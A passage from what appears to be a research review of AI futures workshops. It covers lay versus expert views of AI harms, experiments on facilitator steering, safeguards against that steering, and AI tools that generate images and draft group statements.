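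The evidence that people and experts weigh concerns differently is good, but it comes from questionnaires. The German one took about ten minutes. If an organisation only wants to know whether people mind job losses more than its advisers do, a survey is cheaper than a workshop and can reach a more representative group. A workshop is more useful for finding out what people would accept in exchange. Members of the Snohomish assembly, for instance, discussed the cost of keeping every employee before they voted on limiting replacement by AI.

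#### Could better-chosen experts speak for the public?

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that an organisation can close the gap by choosing experts who resemble the people affected. The study compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI, who included executives, researchers, political advisers and artists. The 330 participants wrote down their own fears and hopes, then chose between pairs of statements based on what the influential people had said.

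Younger influential people matched the public best, followed by academics and people who weren't billionaires. But the views of women and people of colour on the list were a poor match for those of women and people of colour in the public. A female chief executive may share few of the worries of a woman who cleans offices. The groupings are crude and the list contains only 41 women and non-binary people, so this is a warning rather than a measurement of any particular panel.

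Job losses were the most common theme in both groups. The public wrote more about medicine and misinformation, while the influential people talked about privacy, regulation and conflict between countries. Some of the difference probably comes from how Moreira and colleagues collected the views. They took the influential people's views from *Time*'s interviews, in which journalists had tailored the questions to each person's achievements, so a chip manufacturer, for example, may not have been asked about loneliness.

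### Has anyone found a harm that experts had missed?

A survey like the German one can't reveal new harms because the researchers write the statements; people would have to answer in their own words. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked Americans to write a short story about how personal chatbots might affect people and society, for better or worse. The writers worked alone and online, not in a workshop, and also explained why the effects in their stories mattered to them.

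The researchers kept 106 stories after removing those that were off-topic or probably written by AI. They marked each passage that described an effect, grouped similar passages, and adjusted the groups as they read more. They then recorded which effects appeared in each story. Forty-seven stories described benefits to individuals, and 40 described harms to them. Twenty-six described harm to society, but only five described a benefit.

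White writers were more likely than other writers to describe undesirable effects (59% versus 44%). This surprised the researchers because AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour. Writers who had at least sometimes experienced discrimination described fewer benefits, but that difference was not statistically significant.

I would be wrong to build much on the result for race.

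The researchers tested nine characteristics against two outcomes, for a total of 18 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one should look significant by chance, and one did. They describe the finding as exploratory.

Some stories described people abandoning religion or having fewer children because they spend so much time with chatbots. Others were about what would be left for humans to do. Kieslich and colleagues argue that such worries go beyond earlier impact assessments, which deal mostly with tangible and measurable risks. But they had no expert group to compare the stories with.

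Experts have related worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which specialists give their judgements over several rounds. Of its 272 experts, 127 had expertise in the "loss of human agency and autonomy". That category is broad enough to cover many of the stories about lost skills and dependence, so whether those stories contain a new harm depends on how finely one divides the list of risks. But the panel had regional gaps, with only two of the experts who gave a region coming from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

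It is also hard to separate the writers' own ideas in these stories from what they had heard. Many worried about unemployment and fake news, which the media discuss constantly, and the researchers thought some were drawing on that debate. The instructions had also told everyone that chatbots have problems with accuracy, privacy and bias, so a story about a chatbot that leaks secrets may reflect the instructions as much as the writer's experience.

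#### Three groups, one task

An earlier study comes closer to a direct test, because different groups did nearly the same task. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) collected usable stories about generative AI and the news from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 information technology workers, all living in the European Union. The instructions differed only in the main character, who had to belong to the writer's own group.

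All three groups wrote about job losses, factual errors, sensationalism, bias and the difficulty of telling fact from fiction. Only the news consumers wrote about mental harm and about growing tired of the media. Only the technology workers raised freedom of expression and a lack of regulation, and only the content creators wrote about the blurring of journalism and advertising.

These differences are less reliable than they look. The researchers recorded "hacking" as a concern only for technology workers and "cybersecurity" only for news consumers, although the two overlap heavily. They recorded copyright only for news consumers, which is odd because content creators have the most to lose from copying. Two researchers developed the themes from 30 stories and one then coded the rest, and they don't report hiding from the coders which group each writer belonged to.

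With groups this small, chance alone could also produce a difference between them. If one person in 50 in every group would think of a particular harm, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will turn up in exactly one group's stories and look like that group's special concern. Finally, working in information technology doesn't make someone an expert on the risks of AI in journalism, so even a real difference between the groups would not show what an expert process misses.

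#### Stories written by AI

Later work by some of the same researchers uses language models to write the scenarios, which makes it possible to produce many more but changes what lay participants contribute. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), lay people start from scenarios about AI in the news and propose what to do about each harm and who should do it. Their proposals may be valuable, but the exercise can't show whether they would have thought of the harms themselves.

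*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) also uses a model to rate how severe, widespread and plausible the harms are, since asking people to rate every scenario would take too much time and money. The researchers compared the model's ratings with those of lay people on 234 scenarios, each rated by six or seven people. They also tried other models, and two Claude models consistently gave lower scores than OpenAI's o3-mini. The models didn't differ significantly in how much a score changed when someone rewrote the scenario. Such ratings may help in comparing policies, but they are a poor substitute for asking people how bad a harm would be, because the scores depend on which model is used.

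Neither study compares lay, expert and AI-written scenarios on equal terms. Doing so would be fairly cheap and would show whether a model's list already contains most of what a workshop produces.

### What participants miss

The strongest evidence against relying on workshops alone comes from a survey of 960 Americans in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, many of them based on real incidents, and designed each to illustrate one of 12 ways generative AI fails. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked the scenarios, with four assigned to each. At least three of the four agreed with the researchers on 21 of the 24.

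Some participants read only about a use of the chatbot, such as finding nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and then said what could go wrong. In their answers, 28% mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned hallucination, where AI makes things up. They rarely mentioned developers collecting data improperly or people using AI maliciously, although both are common in reported incidents. Participants noticed failures they could see on the screen but mostly missed those that began earlier, when a company chose its data or decided to release the product.

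The design probably made this gap look larger. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which the researchers admit may have discouraged people from thinking about malicious users. Almost all participants also used generative AI. The few non-users mentioned improper data collection more often, and one said generative AI was "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". A workshop that recruits only keen users could easily miss this concern.

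Participants also raised consequences missing from Li and colleagues' initial list of harms, including wasted time, legal trouble, and punishment at work or college for using AI where it wasn't allowed. This is the best evidence here that lay people can extend an expert list. But the list came from publicly reported incidents, which seldom include an office worker being warned for using a chatbot, and an employment lawyer would have thought of that case immediately.

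Workshops may also miss slow changes in the economy. In the Pew surveys, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers over 20 years, but only 33% of the public did. The experts could be wrong, since forecasts that far ahead often are. Still, drivers who consider their jobs safe might spend the day of a workshop on dashboard cameras and never discuss retraining.

Giving participants a list of known risks would help them identify more risks, but it would also make it harder to tell which worries were their own. The Global AI Dialogues made a sensible compromise, with facilitators handing out risk cards only when a group began to run out of ideas. If facilitators also mark which ideas came before the cards, organisers will have a record of what people thought of unaided.

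### Facts that only local people know

The evidence that workshops uncover local facts experts miss consists of individual examples, some of them convincing. Frontline workers noticed errors in the algorithm that scored homeless people. Residents of Ocean View pointed out that navigation apps often fail to recognise informal settlements. Specialists could have learned these things, but only by asking someone or visiting.

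An online crowd is less useful for this purpose, because someone reading a description of a government tool at home doesn't know details such as when the appeals office closes or whether anyone there answers the phone. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022) used an online crowd to anticipate the effects of algorithms that governments use to make decisions. The crowd produced a range of issues, and the study presents the method as a complement to other assessments.

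Experience can mislead people too. Krick (2025), in *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens' Insights and Non-Knowledge*, treats practical experience as a form of expertise and asks when claims based on it are reliable. An organiser can often check claims about local facts. If care workers say the rota allows no time to drive between two villages, the organiser can look at the rota and drive the route. A care worker's claim that the software will make clients feel abandoned is harder to check, because it predicts how other people will feel.

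Staff also have local knowledge of how their managers assign blame, which specialists in liability lack. In the *Time* comparison, a healthcare worker feared that staff would be liable when AI misdiagnosed a patient. Home care workers and office workers had raised similar fears in separate studies.

None of these examples proves that a workshop was necessary. An expert who spent a week interviewing care workers might learn as much as a workshop, and perhaps more from those who don't speak up in groups. A workshop should be compared with the expert process the organisation would otherwise have used. If that process is a consultant reading the supplier's documents, a workshop is very likely to add facts.

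### Objections to what the system is for

Experts are often hired to make a system safer or more accurate, so they have little reason to ask whether anyone should build it. People who will live with the system aren't limited to that task. For example, some of the chatbot storytellers wanted to keep certain activities for humans, and the Snohomish assembly voted unanimously that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution.

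But experts also object to some uses of AI. In the German survey, they were slightly more negative than the public about AI deciding on people's deaths (−58 against −51). The public was more negative about AI running companies (−34 against −22) and holding leadership positions at work (−30 against −17). In the Pew survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. If an organisation's experts raise no objections, it may have asked too many people who work in the industry.

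Workshops often fail to collect these objections because the task takes AI for granted, as in Ocean View and the Global AI Dialogues. So although workshops seem well suited to finding objections that experts miss, there is little evidence that they do.

An organisation could improve on this with almost no extra effort. Before anyone sees a demonstration, it could ask both the workshop participants and its own advisers to write down whether it should have the system at all, and why. It could then compare the two groups' answers to the same question, which most of the studies so far can't do.

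## How far can a facilitator steer the result?

A facilitator who wants a particular answer can change some people's votes within 15 minutes, while one trained to keep quiet may have no measurable effect. The evidence comes from experiments on subjects other than AI, such as gas revenue and a minimum wage, and nearly all of it covers only the group discussion. The decisions organisers make before and after the workshop may well matter more.

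### Where steering can enter

Steering can start with the question the workshop asks. If the invented home-care workshop had kept the council's question about how to get the most from scheduling software, a care worker who wanted no such software would have had to reject the question before she could give her view, and few people do that in front of strangers.

Seed scenarios, the examples organisers supply to get people started, narrow the subject further. The Afrikaaps demonstrations may have done this in Ocean View. People who have only a few hours and don't know the subject well will sensibly build on the one example they have seen. If every seed scenario is about an AI tool that needs improving, the group will probably suggest improvements.

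Invited experts influence what participants believe is possible. In the home-care example, one manager's statement about staff numbers was enough to rule out letting clients choose their care workers. A manager from another council might have disagreed.

Facilitators have to rule some things off topic, or the group would never finish. But such a ruling can also settle an argument about what the workshop is for, as in the Snohomish dispute over data centres.

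A facilitator can also steer the result by choosing whom to probe, which is harder to notice. When she says "Tell me more", the speaker usually gives a longer and more quotable answer. Suppose she says it to people with practical suggestions and says "Thank you" to people who object to the software altogether. Everyone will have had a turn, but the notes will be full of practical suggestions. She may not realise she is doing it, since people tend to ask about what interests them.

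Then somebody sorts the notes and names the piles, and both choices can change the result. The home-care cards about tracking could have been sorted into another theme, where they would have been easy to miss. Even if the facilitators had kept those cards together, naming the pile "attitudes to technology" would have hidden the complaint.

The final report leaves the most room to steer the result, because its writer chooses the order, the quotations and words such as "some" and "many". "Participants wanted human oversight" and "Participants wanted no software or, failing that, human oversight" could describe the same workshop, but a council would respond differently to each.

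Participants can see a facilitator shake her head. They can't see a scenario that nobody wrote, and they may never read the report.

### Three scripted statements

Spada and Vreeland (2010) describe a test of open steering in *Participatory Decision Making*. They let the 107 students on a politics course choose their own requirements by majority vote. The class had to choose either three short papers or one short paper and one long one, and either one final exam or two separate exams. The students recorded their preferences, discussed each choice for 15 minutes in 24 groups of about five, and then voted by secret ballot. The students didn't know they were in an experiment.

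Each group had a moderator, a graduate student with no power over its members' grades. In some discussions, the moderator read three neutral statements, one each at the beginning, middle and end. In others, the three statements supported one of the options, and the moderator also nodded at students who agreed and shook their head at those who didn't. The moderators who took sides said the script made them feel paralysed.

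With a neutral moderator, students changed their opinion in 15 of 90 cases (17%). When the moderator pushed towards a change, they changed it in 25 of 66 cases (38%). When the moderator pushed against a change by supporting what the student already wanted, they changed it in none of 58 cases.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Spada and Vreeland assigned a script to each group discussion, not to each student, so the 214 votes came from only 48 discussions. If one student makes a persuasive case for short papers, four or five votes at the table may move together, and treating them as independent counts the same event several times. If votes in the same discussion had a fairly modest correlation of 0.3, the 214 votes would contain about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the 21-point difference between pushing towards change and staying neutral would only just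 be statistically significant.

Later in the paper, Spada and Vreeland use models that account for the students' groups. All eight effects go in the expected direction. In three cases, the model could not estimate the effect because no student moved against the moderator's push. Three of the other five effects are statistically significant, but one of these becomes significant only after the researchers add more variables to a model of 22 students.

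#### What the zero hides

The paper also prints the raw votes. Sorting them by what each student wanted before the discussion gives a different impression of the results.

| Student's view before the discussion | Changed with a neutral moderator | Changed when pushed towards change | Changed when pushed against change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured the popular option | 1 of 69 | 10 of 49 | 0 of 53 |
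| Favoured the unpopular option | 6 of 13 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Undecided | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 | – |
| All | 15 of 90 | 25 of 66 | 0 of 58 |

The top row is good evidence that a moderator can pull people away from a majority view. Only one student in 69 left the popular option under a neutral moderator, but about one in five did when the moderator argued for the alternative.

The zero is less impressive because 53 of the 58 students already favoured the popular option, and students like them hardly ever changed anyway. More than half of the changes under neutral moderators came from undecided students who picked a side. Spada and Vreeland conclude that moderators are much better at reinforcing opinions than at changing them, but most of the support for this comes from five students in the minority who did not change their minds.

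The moderators also didn't change either decision. They pushed in both directions, and the majorities were large. At the start, 86 students preferred the three short papers and 16 preferred the alternative. Workshop votes are often closer. In the home-care example, "Nobody to ring" beat "Being tracked" by 11 dots to 7, so moving three dots from the first to the second would have reversed their order.

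Real moderators can also do much more than read a script. In 2009, one of the two researchers sat in on the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends its money. He saw moderators interrupt, shout, and warn that people who criticised the city government would get no funding for their projects. In the student experiment, moderators who rated their own ability as high changed 18 of 37 minds when they pushed for change, compared with 7 of 29 for the others. Spada and Vreeland say this might be an argument for choosing inexperienced moderators, but they hesitate to make it because they didn't assign ability at random.

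### Leaders with opinions of their own

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2007) studied discussion leaders who had real opinions, unlike the student moderators, who were acting. Citizens of São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the coast of Africa, met in groups to discuss national economic priorities, including what to do with oil money. The organisers randomly assigned civil society leaders and public officials to run the meetings. According to Spada and Vreeland, the leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

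Humphreys and colleagues published a separate note on how to interpret this figure, known as R-squared, along with a confidence interval for it. The figure measures the share of the differences between groups that leaders account for, rather than the share of each decision. If 95 groups out of 100 put health first, leaders could account for a third of the remaining disagreement and still have almost no effect on the country's priorities.

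Chance also inflates an R-squared when each leader runs only a few meetings. Suppose 40 leaders run 100 meetings and have no influence at all. With only two or three meetings each, their averages would still differ by luck, and those differences would appear to explain about 39% of the variation. A reader therefore has to compare "over a third" with what the same number of leaders and meetings would produce by chance.

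The study also found that participants' opinions moved towards those of their leaders, which is harder to explain by luck. But the researchers recorded the leaders' opinions a week after the meetings, so a leader could have picked them up from the group. Spada and Vreeland find this unlikely, because the leaders would have to be both highly influential and very easily influenced.

*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways the São Tomé researchers found that a leader can influence the result. The leader may persuade people, people may hide their disagreement with the leader, or the leader may report more agreement than there was. Letting people answer in private afterwards helps with hidden disagreement and false reports, but not with persuasion, because a persuaded person gives the same answer in private.

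#### Union leaders at the table

Someone can steer a group without running it. For *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2024) worked with Myanmar's largest trade union confederation as it prepared for negotiations on the national minimum wage. Between December 2019 and March 2020, garment workers met in 202 groups of five or six people to discuss for half an hour what the wage should be. The researchers randomly placed a union leader in some of the groups, without announcing who the leader was or giving them any instructions.

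In groups without a leader, workers' preferred wage after the discussion differed from the union's by about 1,200 kyat a day on average, when the legal minimum was 4,800. In groups with a leader, the gap was 22% smaller. Workers did not move towards the view of the typical worker in their group, and their expectations of what the negotiations would achieve did not move towards the union's. Leaders from the workers' own factory appeared to have more influence than leaders from another factory, but the difference could be due to chance.

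Workers in the groups with leaders said roughly a third fewer words than those in the groups without leaders. Yet they reported feeling more engaged, and observers rated their groups as more active. The steered groups would therefore have scored better on a satisfaction form at the end of the day.

Whether this counts as bias depends on how the organisers use the result. In the transcripts, the leaders seldom mentioned their position and mostly brought in information that supported the union's figure. Workers may have ended up with better-informed opinions, and a union is entitled to persuade its members. But it would be misleading to put a union leader at every table and then announce that workers had reached the union's view independently. The same goes for an employer who seats an enthusiastic user of the new AI system in each group.

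### Why Tanzania's facilitators left no mark

In April 2015, 370 people from a nationally representative sample travelled to Dar es Salaam to spend two days discussing what Tanzania should do with its newly discovered natural gas. Sandefur and colleagues knew about the São Tomé result and designed the event to prevent a repeat. They randomly divided participants into 25 groups of about 15. Each group had a trained facilitator, who was supposed to encourage participants to speak without giving an opinion of his or her own.

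Discussion clearly changed minds. Compared with a control group, support for distributing gas revenue to households as cash fell by 0.29 standard deviations, and support for selling gas abroad rose by 0.27. But the facilitators' own views made no detectable difference. When a facilitator scored one point higher on an index of opinion, group members scored about 0.02 points higher after the event. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.07, so the study was large enough to detect a substantial effect.

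This doesn't contradict the student experiment. Spada and Vreeland told moderators to push, while the Tanzanian organisers told facilitators not to, so one study measures what a facilitator can do and the other what a restrained facilitator does by accident. Several other features of the Tanzanian event could also have helped:

- Groups didn't have to reach a consensus or vote.
- Participants gave their final opinions by telephone weeks later, when the influence of a persuasive afternoon might have faded.
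- Organisers reshuffled the groups halfway through, so people spent only half of the discussions with the same members.
- Everyone had heard balanced information and questioned experts, which gave them something to rely on other than the facilitator.

Private answers can't fully explain the difference. The students voted by secret ballot and the Myanmar workers filled in individual surveys, yet both groups' views shifted. The facilitators' restraint is the most plausible reason, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

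The Tanzanian test also can't detect influences that all the groups shared, because it only compares groups with different facilitators. All 370 people saw the same video and questioned experts at the same event. If the experts had been biased against cash payments, they would have influenced every group in the same direction, and comparing facilitators would not have revealed it. Participants did turn against cash payments, which Tanzania's policy elite also opposed. People who watched the video but didn't attend the event kept their opinions, so something about the event itself caused the change, but it could have been either good arguments or biased experts.

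To guard against bias, the organisers had researchers, industry, civil society groups, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties contribute to and approve the video's script. Few AI workshops take this much care with their introductory slides.

### Rules that favour nobody

A facilitator can affect the outcome through the rules of the discussion, without favouring any option. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) tested three ways of opening a discussion. In March 2012, 122 students in Geneva met in 12 groups to discuss whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. The moderators only managed the order of speakers.

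Some groups began with everyone stating and defending a position. In others, people only introduced themselves and were told not to take a position yet. The remaining groups discussed values and facts for about 40 minutes before anyone had to take sides.

| Opening | Average change of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Effect of others' starting views | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions first | 1.0 | 0.2, not significant | Improved |
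| Introductions only | 1.8 | 1.1, significant | No clear change |
| Reflection first | 1.2 | 0.5, not significant | Improved |

The middle column shows how much the group influenced each participant's opinion. With introductions only, if the other members typically started one point more favourable to foreigners' rights, a participant's opinion shifted about 1.1 points further in that direction. Baccaro and colleagues suspect pressure to conform, especially since these students showed no measurable learning that might explain the change.

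The pull of the group was clearly stronger when workshops opened with introductions only than when participants stated their positions first. This difference may reflect stubbornness rather than protection from the group, because people who have defended a view in public may stick to it to avoid losing face. There were only four groups for each opening, and the result for reflection first is too uncertain to distinguish from either of the others.

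Rules on taking turns may matter too. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some groups a rule that everyone had to speak once before anyone spoke twice, for no more than two minutes at a time. Students in these groups were more likely to switch to the unpopular writing option and less likely to switch to the popular exam option. Both effects go against the majority, as one might hope from a rule that gives everyone a turn. The exam result comes from only 22 students, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

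#### Three styles in Magdeburg

In *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes*, von Schneidemesser, Stasiak and Oppold summarise a comparison of whole facilitation styles. They gave three groups in Magdeburg, Germany (17 people in all) the same task of making the city centre more attractive to pedestrians.

One group had instructions and materials but no facilitator, and it produced the most output but was the least satisfied with it. A second group had a facilitator who mixed several techniques, including work in pairs and telephone calls to people outside the room. Its members were the most satisfied and the most willing to stay involved in shaping the city. In the third group, participants took turns speaking to the facilitator, not to each other, while she wrote their points on flip charts. This group noticed far more difference between its members' perspectives than the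 others did.

Each style was tried with only one group of five to seven people, so the members of the third group may simply have disagreed more. But if the style did make the difference, an organiser's report that "participants broadly agreed" could mean that they agreed, or that the discussion was so friendly that nobody found out otherwise. The participants in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* didn't notice many of their own disagreements either.

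When someone raised a problem, the third group's facilitator often asked for a solution. This helps when the subject is benches and crossings. But if someone's problem is that her employer wants software to rate her, the same question nudges her towards proposing better ratings.

Workshops without a facilitator are still steered. The group that ran itself still had a question and printed templates to fill in, and a confident participant can easily take over the facilitator's role.

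### Is imagining easier to steer than voting?

None of these experiments tested a futures workshop on AI. They mostly measured changes in people's views on questions the organisers had already defined. Applying their findings to a workshop requires judging whether people are easier to steer when imagining futures than when voting.

Futures workshops are arguably harder to steer than moderated discussions. A moderator who wants three short papers knows what to push for. A facilitator can't push a group towards an idea, such as a brass bell in every kitchen, unless she has already thought of it, and a group with 20 ideas can ignore her favourite. Participants also don't have to agree on what they imagine, which removes some of the pressure to conform.

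On balance, though, a facilitator can probably steer imagining more easily. The students understood course requirements well and cared about them, and three short statements still changed some students' views. Other research that Spada and Vreeland cite suggests that deliberation changes opinions more when people start with less settled preferences. Care workers who have never seen scheduling software have little basis for questioning an attractive description of it.

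A workshop's results also depend more on interpretation than a ballot count, which anyone can repeat with the same result. A facilitator has to decide that a brass bell means a telephone line, and another might have decided that it meant more night staff. Most workshops also include votes, so their participants are open to the same pressure as the students were.

Steering is also harder to prove in a futures workshop. Spada and Vreeland could detect it because they knew what each student wanted before the discussion, but nobody has a record of what a group would have imagined if it had started from a different scenario.

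If this is right, a facilitator's nods during the fantasy phase affect the result less than the materials beforehand and the sorting afterwards. This is an inference from studies of other tasks. A research team could test it directly by running the same workshop with a few dozen groups, giving half of them a seed scenario in which the software stays and the other half one in which the council cancels it. The people who code the results would not be told which scenario each group received.

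### Which safeguards block which route?

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Evidence | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating facilitators or reshuffling groups | One facilitator's probing and persuasion | Tanzania reshuffled groups and found no facilitator effect, but took several other precautions too | A slant that all the facilitators share |
| Secret first statements | Pressure during the discussion | Indirect, from Geneva, where people stated their positions aloud | A leading question that people read before writing |
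| Reports written by participants | Sorting and writing up | Mainly logic; Tanzanian reports show that trained staff can summarise fairly | A confident participant who holds the pen |
| Published dissent | A report that exaggerates agreement | Mainly logic; Magdeburg suggests that the style of discussion affects how much disagreement people notice | Objections that nobody voiced |
| Parallel groups | Any influence that differs between groups | Comparing groups revealed the effects among the students and in São Tomé | A question, scenario or expert that all groups share |

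Rotating facilitators between groups spreads their influence more than it removes it. The student moderators needed only 15 minutes to influence a group, so a determined facilitator could sway one group before lunch and another after it. Facilitators' influences may partly cancel out if they have different opinions, but not if they all work for the software supplier. Rotation also lets organisers check whether the same demands keep appearing in a particular facilitator's groups, provided each facilitator leads several.

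With secret first statements, participants write down what they want and what worries them before any discussion, and preferably before the demonstration too. The organisers keep these notes and compare them with the final list. Since nobody else knows what a person wrote, she can change her mind without embarrassment, which may have been difficult for the Geneva students who had spoken first. But committing publicly may also have kept those students from drifting with the group, and a private note might not do that. The notes are more certain to be useful as a record. If nine care workers write about being tracked and the report never mentions it, someone should have to explain the omission.

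The evidence on reports is reassuring. In Tanzania, facilitators and independent note-takers each described where their group stood on particular questions, and both sets of descriptions closely matched what participants later said in private. Neither set exaggerated support for the facilitators' views. One set leaned away from those views, a statistically significant result that Sandefur and colleagues describe as no relationship. Their text and table differ on whether the facilitators or the note-takers wrote that set.

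Those summaries covered opinions on fixed questions, however. Deciding what 60 cards about home care have in common leaves far more room for interpretation. Participants can sort the cards themselves, or two people can sort them separately and compare the piles. Photographing every card takes a few minutes and lets others try a different arrangement later. Facilitators' follow-up questions are harder to check without a recording, although automated moderation can leave a complete log of them.

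Dissent is best reported with numbers, because "six of the eight care workers opposed this" is much harder to dismiss than "some concerns remained". The report should also include objections to the workshop's question, or the people who rejected the question will seem to have had no opinion. In a small workplace, a lone dissenter may be easy to identify, so organisers should ask for her permission before they publish anything that points to her.

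Parallel groups are the only safeguard on the list that can reveal a slanted question or seed scenario, and only if the organisers give the groups different ones. Agreement among four identical workshops shows little about the framing. A difference between two groups may also be due to chance. If half of all groups would complain about tracking whatever the framing, two groups would differ on it half the time. Two groups are therefore too few to show that the framing caused one of them to omit a demand, but a demand that appears under two quite different framings deserves more confidence.

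Most employers and councils won't pay for several workshops, but they can still use the Tanzanian idea of having opposing sides approve the material. For the home-care workshop, the supplier could write one seed scenario, the care workers' union could write another, and a clients' group could check the question. Arranging this by email might add a week or two to the preparation.

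## What changes when AI tools help to run the workshop?

AI tools can make a workshop cheaper and let more people take part, but they also take over some of the steps where a workshop is easiest to steer, such as preparing the materials and sorting the notes. Organisers use them to make images or scenarios, summarise and sort what people say, speak for those who can't attend, and moderate. Researchers have run large experiments on moderation and on drafting group statements, but all of them were on policy questions and none took place in a futures workshop. One detailed observational study covers image-making, and very little research exists on speaking for those who can't attend.

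### Pictures of a future city

*Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, from November 2026, studies eight groups at a Japanese science museum. The 31 participants, some of them primary school children, had half an hour to imagine a future park, station or other place with digital signs.

Participants first wrote down their own ideas. The facilitator then showed them an AI-generated picture, prepared in advance, that contained none of those ideas. As the group talked, the facilitator summarised the discussion in a prompt, sometimes generated several pictures, and chose which to show. The group discussed the new picture, and the cycle ran two to four times. People often kept talking while they waited, and anything they said after the facilitator sent the prompt was left out of the next picture unless someone raised it again.

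An idea could disappear when the facilitator wrote the prompt, when the software drew the picture or when the facilitator chose which picture to use. In one group, several people separately suggested using the signs in disasters, for example to show where to evacuate. The facilitator put this in the prompt, but the picture mostly showed one participant's idea of roads that work as signs. The group then discussed traffic lanes, and that participant became central to the conversation. Another participant asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" and made no further recorded contribution. Nobody had rejected the disaster idea, but only the moderator mentioned it in the final presentation.

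The researchers found that discussion generally drifted towards what a picture can show. Groups worked out the shape of displays and the width of pavements, and spent less time on who would use the signs, what information the signs would give and how they would be powered. Three groups let ideas for sound or voice guidance drop, and two did the same with multilingual information. One group worried about surveillance and mistaken identification but didn't discuss either for long. The same drift would be a serious loss in a workshop on AI at work, because a picture can easily show a camera but not who is allowed to watch the footage.

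Whether an idea can be pictured doesn't fully explain which ideas lost people's interest, though, because four groups also lost interest in advertising, one of the easiest things in a city to draw. The pictures may have shifted people's attention from the signs' purpose to their appearance, or people may have tired of their first ideas. No group worked without pictures, so the study can't separate these explanations. The researcher who led the analysis had also suspected while facilitating that the images were narrowing the discussion, but then looked for cases that didn't fit.

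Broader concerns often survived in a new form. Groups kept returning to the need for information that suits the situation and isn't excessive, and for signs that don't spoil the view. An idea for trees that play music survived because the software drew musical notes. In another group, an earlier worksheet prompted participants to think about emergency power, and the idea reached the final presentation. Keeping the original notes on the table is a simple way to preserve ideas that the picture leaves out.

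Pictures also gave people something to object to. One group had proposed displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails. When the group saw them all in one street, a participant said, "I would not want to go to a place like this", and the group began to plan for more greenery. Cards on a wall might not have had that effect. Another group adopted semi-transparent displays that nobody had asked for and presented them as part of its vision. Unless the facilitator records where such an idea came from, a council reading the results will assume residents wanted it.

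Participants liked the images. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the final picture 1.87 for closeness to the future they had imagined, compared with 1.00 for the prepared one. The final picture may have scored higher because it was closer to what people had imagined, or because seeing the pictures had changed what they imagined. The researchers recommend a short pause before each new picture for the group to ask what is missing and who would maintain the things it shows.

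English community organisations have tried similar tools over longer periods. *Future possibilities for AI through community involvement* (Preece, Holcombe and colleagues), a set of workshop slides, presents AI-generated future scenarios for the Birmingham Settlement, a community organisation. In related projects with groups in Stroud and Bristol, people attended regular workshops over a few months and used AI in individual sessions to make pictures of the future they wanted for their community. The organisers then turned the pictures into scenes for a virtual reality headset.

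The slides describe AI as a starting point that can make a community's visions "visible and shareable in a short amount of time", but warn that it has no information about what the community wants. They report no outcomes, so the projects show how AI can be used but don't test it. The individual sessions are worth copying because each person has their own picture, so the road one person wants can't displace the park another wants.

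### Sorting comments and drafting statements

AI saves much more time sorting 6,000 online comments than 60 workshop cards, but hardly anyone will check how it sorted the comments. Two facilitators can sort 60 cards over lunch, and anyone who doubts the result can sort them again. *Agora* (2026) describes the benefits and risks of using AI in research on Polis, an online system that groups people's opinions by how they vote. Language models could help to cluster and summarise very large numbers of contributions, but they could also misrepresent people and concentrate the power to interpret them.

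Other software drafts the group's conclusion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues tested in a large British study in 2024. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains how it works. Participants write down their opinions, one language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. Participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

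*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that slightly more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This is a real but modest advantage, since about 50% would have done so if the two were equally good. Groups were less divided afterwards, and a round of criticism made the statements more popular. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views more than a proportional share.

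Giving a minority extra weight may be welcome in a workshop. In the invented home-care example, seven of the eight care workers objected to being tracked, and no client or relative did. A statement that weighted views by headcount would play down an objection shared by nearly everyone being tracked. But readers of the statement should know that the software tends to give minorities extra weight.

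*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* takes from Volpe the philosophical objection that software built to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. This matters in practice for a futures workshop, because a disagreement can be one of its most useful results. The home-care group, for example, recorded that it could not agree on whether clients may refuse a particular care worker. Software that searches for the statement most people will endorse is unlikely to include that disagreement, so the organisers would have to ask for a separate list of unresolved questions.

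### Speaking for those who aren't in the room

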